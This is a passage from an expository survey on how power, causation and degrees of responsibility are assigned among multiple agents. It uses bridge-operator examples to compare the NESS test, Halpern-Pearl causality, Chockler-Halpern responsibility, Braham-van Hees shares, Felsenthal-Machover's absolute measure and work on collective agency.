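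A more basic objection is that depending on other people's goodwill isn't power. Abizadeh quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who distinguishes people who do well by exercising power from "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* discusses the position of Keith Dowding, who calls it luck when people get what they want without trying, and denies that luck is power. Two towns could have identical bridges, with an operator who always holds the lever in the first town and one who never does in the second. The same driver, with the same truck and skills, can cross only in the first. It is odd to say that the driver becomes less powerful by driving from the first town to the second, and natural to say that the driver was luckier in the first.

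The opposing case is a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out without a word from him. He needs their help at every step, yet he seems more powerful than a boss who has to plead and bribe. Treating the henchmen's loyalty as his good luck would miss why people fear him. Abizadeh also gives a practical reason to count such cases as power. Anyone who wants to change what the henchmen do would be wise to influence the godfather.

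Abizadeh answers the charge of mere luck by requiring that the outcome vary with the agent's preferences. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, you have benefited, but that doesn't show you have power. The same is true of a town's clean water supply, because the pipes would still deliver water if you preferred kombucha. This requirement keeps the definition from counting every benefit as power. It doesn't settle the case of the two towns, because whether the crossing varies with the driver's wishes depends on the operator.

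Abizadeh also applies the idea to a small capitalist who can't move his business away. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other owners would leave if it didn't. If economic conditions changed so that all the owners, including him, preferred higher taxes and better schools, taxes would rise. Abizadeh therefore credits him with power. This goes too far, because changing his preferences alone would not change the tax rate. His preferences and the tax rate move together only because both depend on the other owners' interests.

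Much of the remaining dispute disappears if a claim about an agent's power includes the help that power depends on. The driver can cross if the operator holds and can't if the operator refuses, and both Dowding and Abizadeh can accept this.

Exercising power over an outcome is also different from causing it. A man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed has helped cause the robbery, but has not exercised power to bring it about. Conversely, a farmer with a rainmaking machine might decide to use it only if the day would otherwise stay dry. Abizadeh holds that if it then rains and she leaves the machine off, she has ensured rain without causing it. The standby operator resembles her, because the span would have stayed down whatever the first operator did.

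### Linking causes to strategies

Theories of responsibility for groups of agents follow two traditions, one based on whether the group caused the outcome and the other on whether it had a strategy to avoid it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two by turning a structural causal model into the kind of game that alternating-time temporal logic describes.

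The modeller first marks which variables belong to agents. The agents then move in the order their variables depend on one another, so the responding operator moves after the driver. Each move is an intervention on the agent's variable, and each final state of the game corresponds to the original model after one combination of interventions. If every agent makes the move its equation prescribes, given the earlier moves, the game ends in what actually happened. Kerkhove and her co-authors call these prescribed moves the *causal strategy profile*.

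Their main result for but-for causes is that a group's actions are such a cause of an outcome exactly when the group has a strategy that avoids the outcome while all other agents follow the causal strategy profile. The strategy doesn't have to work whatever the others do, only when they act as specified in the model.

The change can be large, as the paper's example shows. A semi-autonomous car approaches an obstacle with a distracted human at the wheel. A detection system sends a signal, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. Without the signal the assistant would have kept going, so the signal is a but-for cause of avoiding the collision. If the other agents follow their equations, the detection system can therefore bring about a collision by withholding the signal. But it can't guarantee a collision, because the assistant could brake without a signal, and it can't prevent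 one, because the human and the assistant could both ignore the signal and keep going. An agent can therefore be a but-for cause while adding nothing to what any coalition can guarantee.

The link is weaker for causes that pass the test only under a contingency, with other variables held fixed. In the standby case, the first operator alone has a strategy to stop the truck only if we build the game from a model in which the standby's lever is fixed at "not held". If we leave the model unchanged, the first operator and the standby have such a strategy together.

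The "exactly when" in these results needs an extra condition. In the basic case, the driver and the operator together have a strategy that stops the truck. But their joint action is not a but-for cause under the definition Kerkhove and colleagues use, because a cause must not contain a smaller cause, and the driver's action alone is a cause. Their proofs don't check this requirement. The results hold if we add that no smaller part of the group has such a strategy.

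The version with a contingency has a similar gap. With two levers, the operators can stop the truck by both letting go. That doesn't make the first operator's holding a cause with the second lever as its contingency, because if the first operator lets go while the second lever is held as it actually was, the truck still crosses. The strategy has to leave the actions in the contingency unchanged.

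Kerkhove and her co-authors acknowledge other limits. To find causes that need a contingency, someone using the game must already know the contingency. Each game also covers only one context, so an inspector who doesn't know whether the second operator was holding would need a game for each possibility. The method requires models without chance or loops, which excludes the operator who holds nine times out of ten and the game in which the driver's and the operator's best policies depend on each other.

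## Testing several agents as a group

With two levers, the but-for test gives each operator a score of 0 because it changes only one agent's action at a time. Changing several actions at once fixes this. A group influences an outcome if some joint change in its members' actions would alter the outcome while everyone else acts as before. If both operators let go, Y falls from 1 × (1 or 1) = 1 to 1 × (0 or 0) = 0, so the operators influence the crossing as a group.

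This test lets in too many groups. If someone is fishing from the river bank, the group of both operators and the angler also passes, because the operators could let go whatever the angler did. By the same reasoning, we could add everyone in the country. To keep bystanders out, we need a *minimality* condition, under which a group counts only if it passes the test and no smaller group inside it does. The group with the angler then doesn't count, because the two operators pass without the angler.

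Which groups are minimal depends on the starting point. If we start from the actual crossing with two levers, the minimal groups that could have stopped the truck are the driver alone and the two operators together. If we start from a situation where nobody acts, the minimal groups that could get the truck across are the driver with the first operator and the driver with the second.

### Joint causality

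Another way to exclude bystanders is to require that every member make a difference in some circumstances. Cabreros and Storey (2019), in *Causal Models on Probability Spaces*, call a variable causal for Y if setting it to different values would change Y with a probability above zero. They call X and Z *jointly causal* for Y if two conditions hold:

- with X set to some value, Z is causal for Y;
- with Z set to some value, X is causal for Y.

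In their most extreme example, X is smoking, Z is exercise and Y is lung cancer. Nobody has cancer, and each person would get it only by reversing both habits, so a smoker who exercises would have to give up both. This makes no medical sense, but it shows how two variables can be jointly causal when neither is causal alone. In another example, changing a person's exercise always changes the outcome and changing their smoking never does, so smoking fails the second condition, as the angler would.

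Cabreros and Storey later give a general definition for sets of any size, which requires only that two different settings of the whole set would lead to different outcomes. Smoking and exercise meet it as a set even when only exercise matters, so this definition no longer excludes a variable that has no effect. Their rule for three variables avoids the problem by requiring each one to make a difference for some setting of the other two.

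The driver and the two operators satisfy that rule. The driver matters if someone is holding a lever, and each operator matters if the truck is coming and the other operator lets go. The rule doesn't require any of these circumstances to have occurred, so joint causality describes how the variables are connected, not what each person did. For example, a second operator who slept through the crossing would still be jointly causal with the others, because holding the second lever would have mattered if the first operator had let go.

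### The interaction term

Joint causality also doesn't reveal whether agents achieve more together than separately. If two workers each load ten crates, they are jointly causal for the total, yet neither worker's ten crates depend on the other. The *interaction term* measures the difference:

interaction = joint effect − sum of the separate effects

For the workers, the interaction is 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. For the driver and the operator in the basic case, we start with nobody acting. Neither driving nor holding achieves anything alone, but together they get the truck across, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For two operators with a truck already on its way, either one is enough, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive term means that the agents need each other, and a negative term means that they can replace each other.

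The interaction between the driver and the operator is the same when measured from the actual crossing. Withdrawing both changes Y by −1, and so does withdrawing either one, so the interaction is −1 − (−1) − (−1) = 1. The double counting in the but-for test is therefore this same interaction, measured from the case where both agents act instead of the case where neither does. The sign reverses if one agent starts out acting and the other doesn't.

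The interaction also explains the variance that IMPACT left unassigned when the driver and the operator each acted on half of all days. Each agent's action is then 1/2 above or below its average. The product of the two deviations is +1/4 or −1/4 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/16, which equals the unassigned amount.

Larger groups have their own terms. With two levers and nobody acting at the start, the driver has an interaction of 1 with each operator, and the operators have an interaction of 0 with each other because no truck is coming without the driver. The term for all three is their joint effect minus the terms for the smaller groups, or 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The terms add up to the whole effect, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but the formula does not divide a group's term among its members.

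### Plural harm

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they ask who has harmed whom. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot him at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Neither shot harms him on this account, because the other would have killed him anyway. Parfit answers that acts may together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. His principle also needs a minimality condition. Petersson explains in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) that it covers only the smallest group of events without which the victim would have been better off. Without this limit, an unrelated act by Fred Astaire could count as part of the group that harms Parfit.

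The philosopher Neil Feit developed this idea in 2015 into a theory of *plural harm*, on which several events can harm someone together in the way that several pearls can form a circle. He thought the minimal rule was too strict. Suppose three people shoot the same person. Any two of the shots would kill, but one alone would not even injure. Under the minimal rule, each pair of shots counts as harmful, but the three shots together do not. Feit therefore added that any combination of harmful groups is also harmful.

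Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, argue that this addition leads to a contradiction. A man with a headache takes two painkillers, which cure it but give him heartburn. Either pill alone would have cured it without the heartburn. Suppose his wellbeing is 0 with the headache, 10 after one pill and 7 after two. Without pill A he would have been at 10, so taking A harmed him, and the same goes for B. By Feit's rule, taking both pills harmed him. But if he had taken neither pill, he would have been at 0. If we define benefit as the mirror image of harm, taking both pills also benefited him, and nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall.

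Feit's preferred version combines only groups that do equal harm, which doesn't help here because each pill leaves the man 3 points worse off. Feit could also deny that benefit mirrors harm. Carlson and colleagues consider that arbitrary, since the counterfactual account is just as plausible for benefits as for harms.

The painkillers refute the rule for combining groups but not the minimal rule. Under the minimal rule, each pill harms the man, the pair benefits him, and no group does both. Carlson and colleagues reject this rule too, because they think such theories fail to capture central intuitions about harm. Most people would probably agree with them that each of Parfit's shooters harms the victim. None of these theories has that result, because they all keep the but-for test for single events. Similarly, the group test gives credit to the pair of operators but to neither one individually.

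Petersson objects that the group may not make a difference either. In his example, a journal rejects a paper if either of two reviewers recommends rejection. Both recommend it, and each would have done so whatever the other said. If they had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. On this reading, the pair of recommendations makes no difference to the author. Petersson suspects that we overlook this because, when we hear that people harmed someone "together", we imagine accomplices, who would both have backed out if one had.

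Petersson's objection depends on an ambiguity. Saying that a group of events did not occur could mean that at least one of them didn't or that none of them did. A structural causal model removes the ambiguity, because an intervention has to give each variable a value. Setting H = G = 0 is a definite change with a definite result, even if that change is unlikely. Petersson's point still matters if we want to know what would really have happened. If the two operators never lapse at the same time, the group test describes a situation that would never have arisen.

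### Counting the moves that a group removes

The group test can also produce a score. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, study robots, vehicles and pedestrians that get in one another's way. They place the agents on a grid, where each can stay put or move one to four squares in any of four directions, which makes 17 options. A move is feasible if no obstacle or other agent blocks it. The score of a group G with respect to another agent is:

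(moves open to the agent if G had followed its baseline − moves actually open) / moves open if G had followed its baseline

A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. In this study, every agent's baseline is to stay where it is.

Suppose two guards have each lowered a barrier across the road to the bridge, and their baseline is to leave the barriers up. The driver can only wait. If one guard had left a barrier up, the other barrier would still have blocked the road, so each guard's individual score is (1 − 1) / 1 = 0. If both had left their barriers up, the driver could have waited or gone ahead, so their group score is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

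The same thing happens in the paper's main example, where a robot cuts across the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have blocked both moves. Each therefore scores 0 alone, but their group score is positive.

A group can have a positive score even if it includes bystanders, because adding an irrelevant agent leaves the score unchanged. George and colleagues therefore search the smallest groups first. After setting aside agents whose own actions leave the affected agent more moves, they look for single agents that remove moves, then pairs, and so on, dropping each agent from the search once they have found its group. The agents found this way form the top tier. Lower tiers contain agents that remove further moves only in combination with the tiers above.

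Scoring agents one at a time showed the robot restricting only three of the seven pedestrians. The group method showed that it helped to restrict all seven. For one pedestrian, individual scores identified a single agent that was in the way, whereas the group method identified four.

The researchers also ran 250 cases with eight agents in each of three kinds of simulated traffic. The group method found the most additional agents when everyone pushed aggressively across an intersection, fewer when everyone crossed gently in the same direction, and fewest when everyone moved at random. In all three, the number fell once the other agents were far enough away. The agents followed fixed policies and never adapted to one another, so the results show where individual scores miss agents on a grid, but not how often this happens in real traffic.

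The tiers rank agents without assigning each one a share. An agent that blocks a move alone gets the same rank as two agents that must act together to block one. The researchers suggest using Shapley values to divide penalties among individuals.

### When a group behaves like one agent

The driver and the operator can influence the crossing as a group without being a single agent that wants the truck to cross. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as one agent that rationally pursues a goal. The paper's main concern is that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has.

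They start with a detailed model of all the individuals, using the mechanism variables that Hammond and colleagues introduced for games. They then build a simpler model in which one agent stands for the group, along with rules for translating values and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one. The simple model is a valid *causal abstraction* if intervening in the detailed model and translating the result always gives the same outcome probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model.

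Anything counts as an agent if we allow a goal that is always satisfied equally well, because every action is then optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in response to some change in its circumstances.

The first example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither has the reward itself as its goal. Suppose action A leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and action B with probability 0.8, and otherwise they lead to a bad state. A reward follows with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for A and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for B, so the actor chooses B. If we swap the two states'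 reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.66 for A and 0.26 for B, and the actor switches to A.

A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such probabilities, so the simple model is a valid abstraction. The test for single-decision diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, although the system as a whole seems to have one. The simple model solves this puzzle because its combined agent does have the incentive.

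In their second example, they tested whether a country behaves like one agent when its citizens vote on how much to pollute. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total and changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the goals of five imaginary national agents, and checked the predicted pollution levels on 500 new cases. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay at the levels from before any change in preferences.

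| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total benefit. The researchers knew beforehand that a country using this rule is exactly equivalent to a single agent, so the 95% mainly confirms that their training method works. The result for the median vote is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed. Under the last rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country, and treating the countries as agents gave worse predictions than ignoring the change in preferences. The simulation is a deliberately simple illustration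 and doesn't provide evidence about real countries.

### Why neither notion gives individual shares

A group can have influence without being a collective agent. The group test concerns what would happen if the members acted differently, while collective agency depends on how they choose. Two operators who hold their levers out of habit, whatever the circumstances, pass the group test. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a non-trivial agent can't emerge from members whose policies never respond to anything, provided the simple model keeps all the information the members' choices depend on. The citizens under a random dictator also together determine their country's pollution level, yet the attempt to model the country as one agent failed.

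Even agents that share a goal don't always count as a single agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. If both have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for each. The pair therefore doesn't count as one agent if each member simply responds to what the other does, but it would if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt.

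Neither notion determines how much each member contributed. The driver and the operator have an interaction of 1, and we could split it equally or into 0.9 and 0.1 without contradicting the group test. Collective agency provides even less information about individual contributions, because the simple model leaves out the individuals. The model of the actor-critic system has no variable for the critic, and the models of the countries have none for any citizen.

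## Degrees of responsibility for members of a joint cause

Someone deciding on a bonus or a fine for the two operators needs a result for each person, which the group test doesn't provide. Lawyers and computer scientists get individual results by testing each action in a situation where fewer of the others act. Their definitions give only yes-or-no answers, but several researchers have built graded measures on them.

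### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and Honoré first stated the test in *Causation in the Law*, and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in much more detail from 1985 on. An event is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of events with these properties:

- all the events in the set actually happened;
- together they are enough for the outcome;
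- without the event in question, the rest of the set would not be enough.

With two levers, the driver driving and the first operator holding a lever form such a set. Together they are enough for the crossing whatever the second operator does, but driving alone is not. The first operator's holding is therefore a cause, and so is the second operator's, as part of a different set. The angler on the river bank fails the test because removing the angler from a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

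Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, give the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when any two could have done it. No walker passes the but-for test. But each walker is a necessary member of a pair that is sufficient to lift the trunk, so each is a cause of the rescue.

Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, so the test appears to make Claire a cause of it. Wright replies that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern answers that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, since Pamela dies either way. He also doubts that the list of conditions would ever end, because someone could add that Pamela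 had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote. He thinks a proper definition of sufficiency needs structural equations. The bridge example has these equations, which is why the test was easy to apply there.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl based their definition on structural equations from the start. It keeps the but-for test but lets us run it under a *contingency*, in which we first set some other variables to chosen values. In the version Halpern sets out, an action is a cause if it meets the following conditions, labeled AC1 to AC3. The right-hand column shows whether the first operator's holding meets each condition when both operators hold.

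| Condition | First operator, two levers |
|---|---|
| AC1: the action and the outcome both happened | H = 1 and Y = 1 |
| AC2(a): under some contingency, changing the action removes the outcome | With G = 0, changing H to 0 gives Y = 1 × (0 or 0) = 0 |
| AC2(b): with the action unchanged, the outcome still occurs under all or part of the contingency, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values | With H = 1, Y is 1 whether G is 0 or 1 |
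| AC3: no smaller part of the cause would do | H = 1 has no smaller part |

The second operator passes in the same way. The driver passes without any contingency.

AC2(b) has no visible effect here, but the standby case shows why the definition needs it. Let S be 1 if a standby is on duty to take over when the first operator lets go, so G = S × (1 − H). The first operator actually holds, so H = 1 and G = 0. To test whether having a standby on duty helped to cause the crossing, we consider the contingency H = 0. The truck then crosses with a standby and not without one, so AC2(a) is satisfied. AC2(b) also requires the truck to cross with S = 1 and H = 0 when we reset G to its actual value of 0. The truck doesn't cross in that case, so the standby's presence is not a cause. The same condition excludes Billy's throw as a cause when Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first.

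Halpern later modified the definition so that a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. With two levers, G then has to stay at 1, so the first operator's holding is not a cause on its own. The cause is the two operators' holding together, as in the group test. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* notes that Halpern suggests also counting each part of such a joint cause as a cause, which would give the operators the same verdict as before.

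### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

A contingency can be close to what happened or far from it, and Chockler and Halpern use this distance as their measure:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change before the outcome depends on the action. An action that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

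In an election won by eleven votes to none, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a win by six votes to five, every winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1. In a win by 1,001 votes to none, each voter's degree is 1/501.

In the basic bridge case, the driver and the operator each score 1, because the crossing already depends on both of them. With two levers, the driver still scores 1, but the crossing depends on either operator only if the other lets go. That is one change, so each operator scores 1/2. With three levers, each operator would score 1/3.

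This repairs the zero counting of the but-for test but not the double counting. Every agent whose action was necessary has a k of 0 and so scores 1, no matter how many other agents were also necessary. In the basic case, the degree of responsibility therefore equals the difference measure and still adds up to 2 for a single crossing. The election scores aren't shares either, since they total 11/6 in the landslide and 6 in the close vote.

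Chockler and Halpern present the degree as measuring, to some extent, whether there are other potential causes, not as a share. They suggest using it to check how well a system tolerates faults. A component with degree 1 can bring the system down by itself. If every component has a degree of at most 1/3, the system survives any two simultaneous failures. For the two-lever bridge, the scores correctly show that the crossing can survive a lapse by one operator but not by the driver.

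The number of changes depends on which contingencies we accept. In the standby case, we can hold G at its actual value of 0 without changing anything. The first operator's holding is then decisive and scores 1. But in this contingency, the standby watches the lever go up and does nothing. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to suppose instead that the standby has gone home, which is one change, and the first operator scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two answers for Suzy, depending on whether they allow a contingency in which Billy throws but misses, contrary to the story.

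Halpern admits that the definition is "naive". His example is an election in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both back the winner. If each must cast all its votes for one candidate, the smaller voter isn't a cause of the win, and its degree of responsibility is 0. If the larger voter can split its votes four to four, the smaller voter becomes decisive in that case, and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger voter had a thousand.

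He considers several repairs. The score could fall faster, as 1/2^k, or the modeller could give some variables more weight than others. The score could also be the fraction of possible changes that make the action decisive. The larger voter gave the winner eight votes but could have given any number from zero to seven. The smaller voter is decisive for three of these eight alternatives, so the smaller voter would score 3/8. None of these repairs would lower the score of an agent whose action was necessary.

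### Averaging over what the agent believed

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts. Chockler and Halpern calculate the degree of blame, as in the firing squad example, by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considers possible.

Suppose the first operator knows a truck is coming but can't see the second lever, and thinks the second operator will hold it with probability 0.9. The first operator's degree of blame for the crossing is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. If the second operator does hold the lever, the first operator's degree of responsibility is 1/2, whatever the first operator believed.

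The degree of blame also depends on whose beliefs we use and when. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's fatal side effect has a degree of blame of 0 given what the doctor believed, but a high one given what a doctor should have known. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises each neighbour's risk of a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs its victim $300, so before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs each neighbour $30 on average. Once a neighbour has a cold, the probability that they would not have caught it without the spraying is 10/30. The farmer's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

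### Counting memberships in sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees propose a measure that does divide the outcome among the agents. They start from the NESS test and count the sufficient sets in which a given agent's action is necessary. Dividing this number by the total for all agents gives the agent's *degree of causation*, so the degrees always add up to 1.

For two levers, the count goes as follows:

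| Sufficient set | Driver necessary? | First operator necessary? | Second operator necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, first operator | yes | yes | not in the set |
| Driver, second operator | yes | not in the set | yes |
| Driver, both operators | yes | no | no |
| Number of sets | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of causation | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

In the basic case there is one sufficient set, which needs both agents, so each gets 1/2.

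Many legal scholars and philosophers prefer a stricter NESS test that considers only sets with no superfluous members. This would remove the set with both operators and change the degrees to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Braham and van Hees reject the stricter count because of cases like this one. A committee of five passes a proposal if the chair votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. The sets without superfluous members are the chair alone and the four possible trios of other members. The chair belongs to one of these sets and each other member belongs to three, so the chair gets 1/13 and the others get 3/13 each. It makes little sense to give the smallest share to the only person who could have passed the proposal alone. If sets can include superfluous members, the chair gets 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each.

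A harder problem is deciding what counts as one action. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin would kill all the fish. Each firm's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the first firm buys the third and keeps dumping both toxins, the basic method gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each, even though one dumps two fatal toxins and the other dumps one. Braham and van Hees therefore treat each action as if a separate player had performed it, then add up the results for each real agent, which gives the merged firm 2/3.

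This refinement gives a surprising result in the basic bridge case. D, H1, H2 and H3 are all necessary, so each gets 1/4, which makes the driver's degree of causation 1/4 and the operator's 3/4. If we also split the driving into three minutes, both get 1/2. If we split only the holding, and into seconds, the operator gets 180/181. Braham and van Hees assume that there is exactly one appropriate way to divide behaviour into actions. This assumption is plausible for three different toxins, but not for an operator who keeps a hand on a lever.

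They also warn against reading the degrees as moral responsibility. A junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed instead, stays silent. The order and the silence were both necessary, so each officer has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but the senior officer had the authority to stop the execution and is clearly more morally responsible.

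### Felsenthal and Machover's objection to shares

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, respond to an earlier draft of *Degrees of Causation*. They accept the NESS test but object to making shares the basic quantity, because shares don't show whether a voter could have changed the outcome alone. Suppose three people all vote for a proposal. Each gets a share of 1/3 whether the rules require a majority or unanimity, even though each voter could have stopped the proposal alone under unanimity and none could have under majority rule.

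A member's degree of causation can also fall when it should rise. Suppose a proposal needs 11 votes, one shareholder has six, another has five, and five more have one each. If everyone votes in favour, the largest shareholder's degree of causation is 11/23, or about 0.478. If that shareholder then buys one of the single votes and everyone again votes in favour, its degree of causation falls to 17/36, or about 0.472. If the shareholders were instead polluters splitting a fine in proportion to their degrees of causation, the worst polluter could lower its fine by taking over a smaller one and dumping that firm's waste as well.

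We can answer part of this objection by counting each unit of waste separately, as Braham and van Hees do for quantities of the same toxin. All 16 units then get equal shares, and the largest polluter's share rises from 6/16 to 7/16. But a shareholder who has to cast all its votes together performs only one action, so the paradox remains for such agents.

Felsenthal and Machover propose an absolute measure instead. Among the agents who acted in favour of the outcome, some combinations would have been enough to produce it. An agent's responsibility is the proportion of these combinations that would have failed without that agent. If every combination is equally likely, this is the probability that the agent could have prevented the outcome, given that the outcome occurs. Each voter scores 1 under unanimity and 1/2 under majority rule.

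With two levers, the driver is necessary in all three sufficient combinations and scores 1, while each operator is necessary in one of the three and scores 1/3. The following table compares the measures, treating holding as a single step.

| Measure | One lever: driver, operator | Two levers: driver, each operator | Three levers: driver, each operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference measure | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
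| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1/3 |
| Degree of causation | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/5, 1/5 | 7/10, 1/10 |
| Absolute measure | 1, 1 | 1, 1/3 | 1, 1/7 |

The absolute measure gives the operators less credit than the degree of responsibility does, and the gap widens as levers are added. The absolute measure depends on the number of combinations in which an operator is needed, while the degree of responsibility depends only on the nearest such combination.

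Felsenthal and Machover also considered counting combinations that include people who didn't act. Under that method, if the second operator slept through the crossing, the first would score 1/3, although the truck depended on the first alone. They prefer to leave out the sleeper, which gives the first operator a score of 1, because an agent who was actually decisive should never score lower than one who would have been decisive only in other circumstances.

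They allow that shares may be useful for dividing a fixed reward or penalty, as long as we calculate them from the absolute scores. For the driver and a single operator, this again turns scores of 1 and 1 into shares of 1/2 and 1/2. The split is equal because the two agents are interchangeable in the equation Y = D × H, so any rule that treats such agents alike and makes the shares add up to 1 must produce it.

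### The counterfactual NESS definition

Any flaw in the NESS test carries over to all these counts. Braham and van Hees's version links each agent's choice directly to the outcome, so it can't represent a standby who reacts to the first operator. The natural extension applies the test to each link separately and calls an event a cause if a chain of links that pass the test leads from it to the outcome.

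This gives an absurd result when the first operator lets go and the standby steps in. Letting go is enough to make the standby hold, and the standby's holding, together with the driving, is enough for the truck to get across. The first operator's letting go therefore counts as a cause of the crossing.

To avoid this, *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* uses the *counterfactual NESS* definition, which Beckers published in 2021. It adds the condition that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome along the same path or any part of it. Letting go leads to the crossing through the standby's lever. Holding would have led to it directly, which is the same path without the standby, so letting go is not a cause. When the first operator holds, the path is direct. Letting go would have led to the crossing only by the longer path through the standby, so holding is a cause. With two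 independent levers, each operator's holding is a cause, because letting go would not have led to the crossing along any path.

The counterfactual NESS definition also corrects a fault in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Suppose Ann loads Bob's gun, but Bob doesn't fire. Carl, who fires only if Bob doesn't, shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. If Ann had not loaded the gun and Bob had pulled the trigger, Carl would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him. Under the modified definition, Ann's loading and Bob's not firing therefore form a joint cause, so Ann is part of the cause of the death even though the gun she loaded was never fired. The counterfactual NESS definition excludes her, because loading the gun could be necessary only to a set that includes Bob's shot, and Bob never fired.

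The same paper proposes its own degree of responsibility, which combines the agent's estimates of how much the action raised the probability of the outcome and how much it raised the probability that the agent would cause it. Suppose everyone knows that the first operator nearly always holds and the second rarely does, and today both hold. The first operator gets the higher degree because they expected no help. An experiment by Kirfel and Lagnado, which the paper cites, found a similar pattern. People gave more responsibility to the agent who acted as usual when either of two actions was enough, and to the agent who acted out of character when both were needed.

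### Pivotality and criticality in people's judgments

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a police siege in London in which three marksmen shot and killed an armed man. The post-mortem found that each of his three wounds could have killed him by itself. On the formal definition, each marksman's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The paper examines whether people's ordinary judgments follow this measure, which psychologists call an agent's *pivotality*.

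Earlier experiments by the same group found that people give an agent more responsibility the closer the agent was to making a difference. They also found a clear exception when both members of a two-person team failed at their parts and the team failed. If one success would have been enough, each member was decisive and has a pivotality of 1. If the team needed both successes, each has a pivotality of only 1/2, because the team would still have failed through the other's failure. Participants nevertheless gave each member more responsibility when the team had needed both.

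To account for this, Lagnado and colleagues add *criticality*, which is how important an agent seems before anyone acts. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, give the formula:

criticality = 1 − (probability of team success if the agent fails) / (probability of team success if the agent succeeds)

When the team needs every member to succeed, it can't succeed after one member fails, so each member's criticality is 1. When one success is enough and the other member succeeds half the time, a member's criticality is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5.

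Unlike the difference measure, this ratio doesn't give the operator a lower score when the driver is unreliable. If the driver turns up on half of all days, a single operator makes an average difference of only 0.5 but has a criticality of 1 − 0/0.5 = 1. Unreliable substitutes still raise the operator's score, as they do with the difference measure. In the basic case, the driver and the operator both have a criticality of 1, so the formula doesn't divide influence between them either.

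The 2013 study tested the combined model on teams that needed every member, any one member, or a mixture of the two. Both pivotality and criticality had a significant effect on judgments, and Lagnado and colleagues report that the model also explains their earlier results. The model needs both parts because pivotality alone predicts the wrong order in the exception above. Halpern mentions another departure, found in 2012, in which people seem to consider how many ways an agent could become decisive as well as how close the nearest one is.

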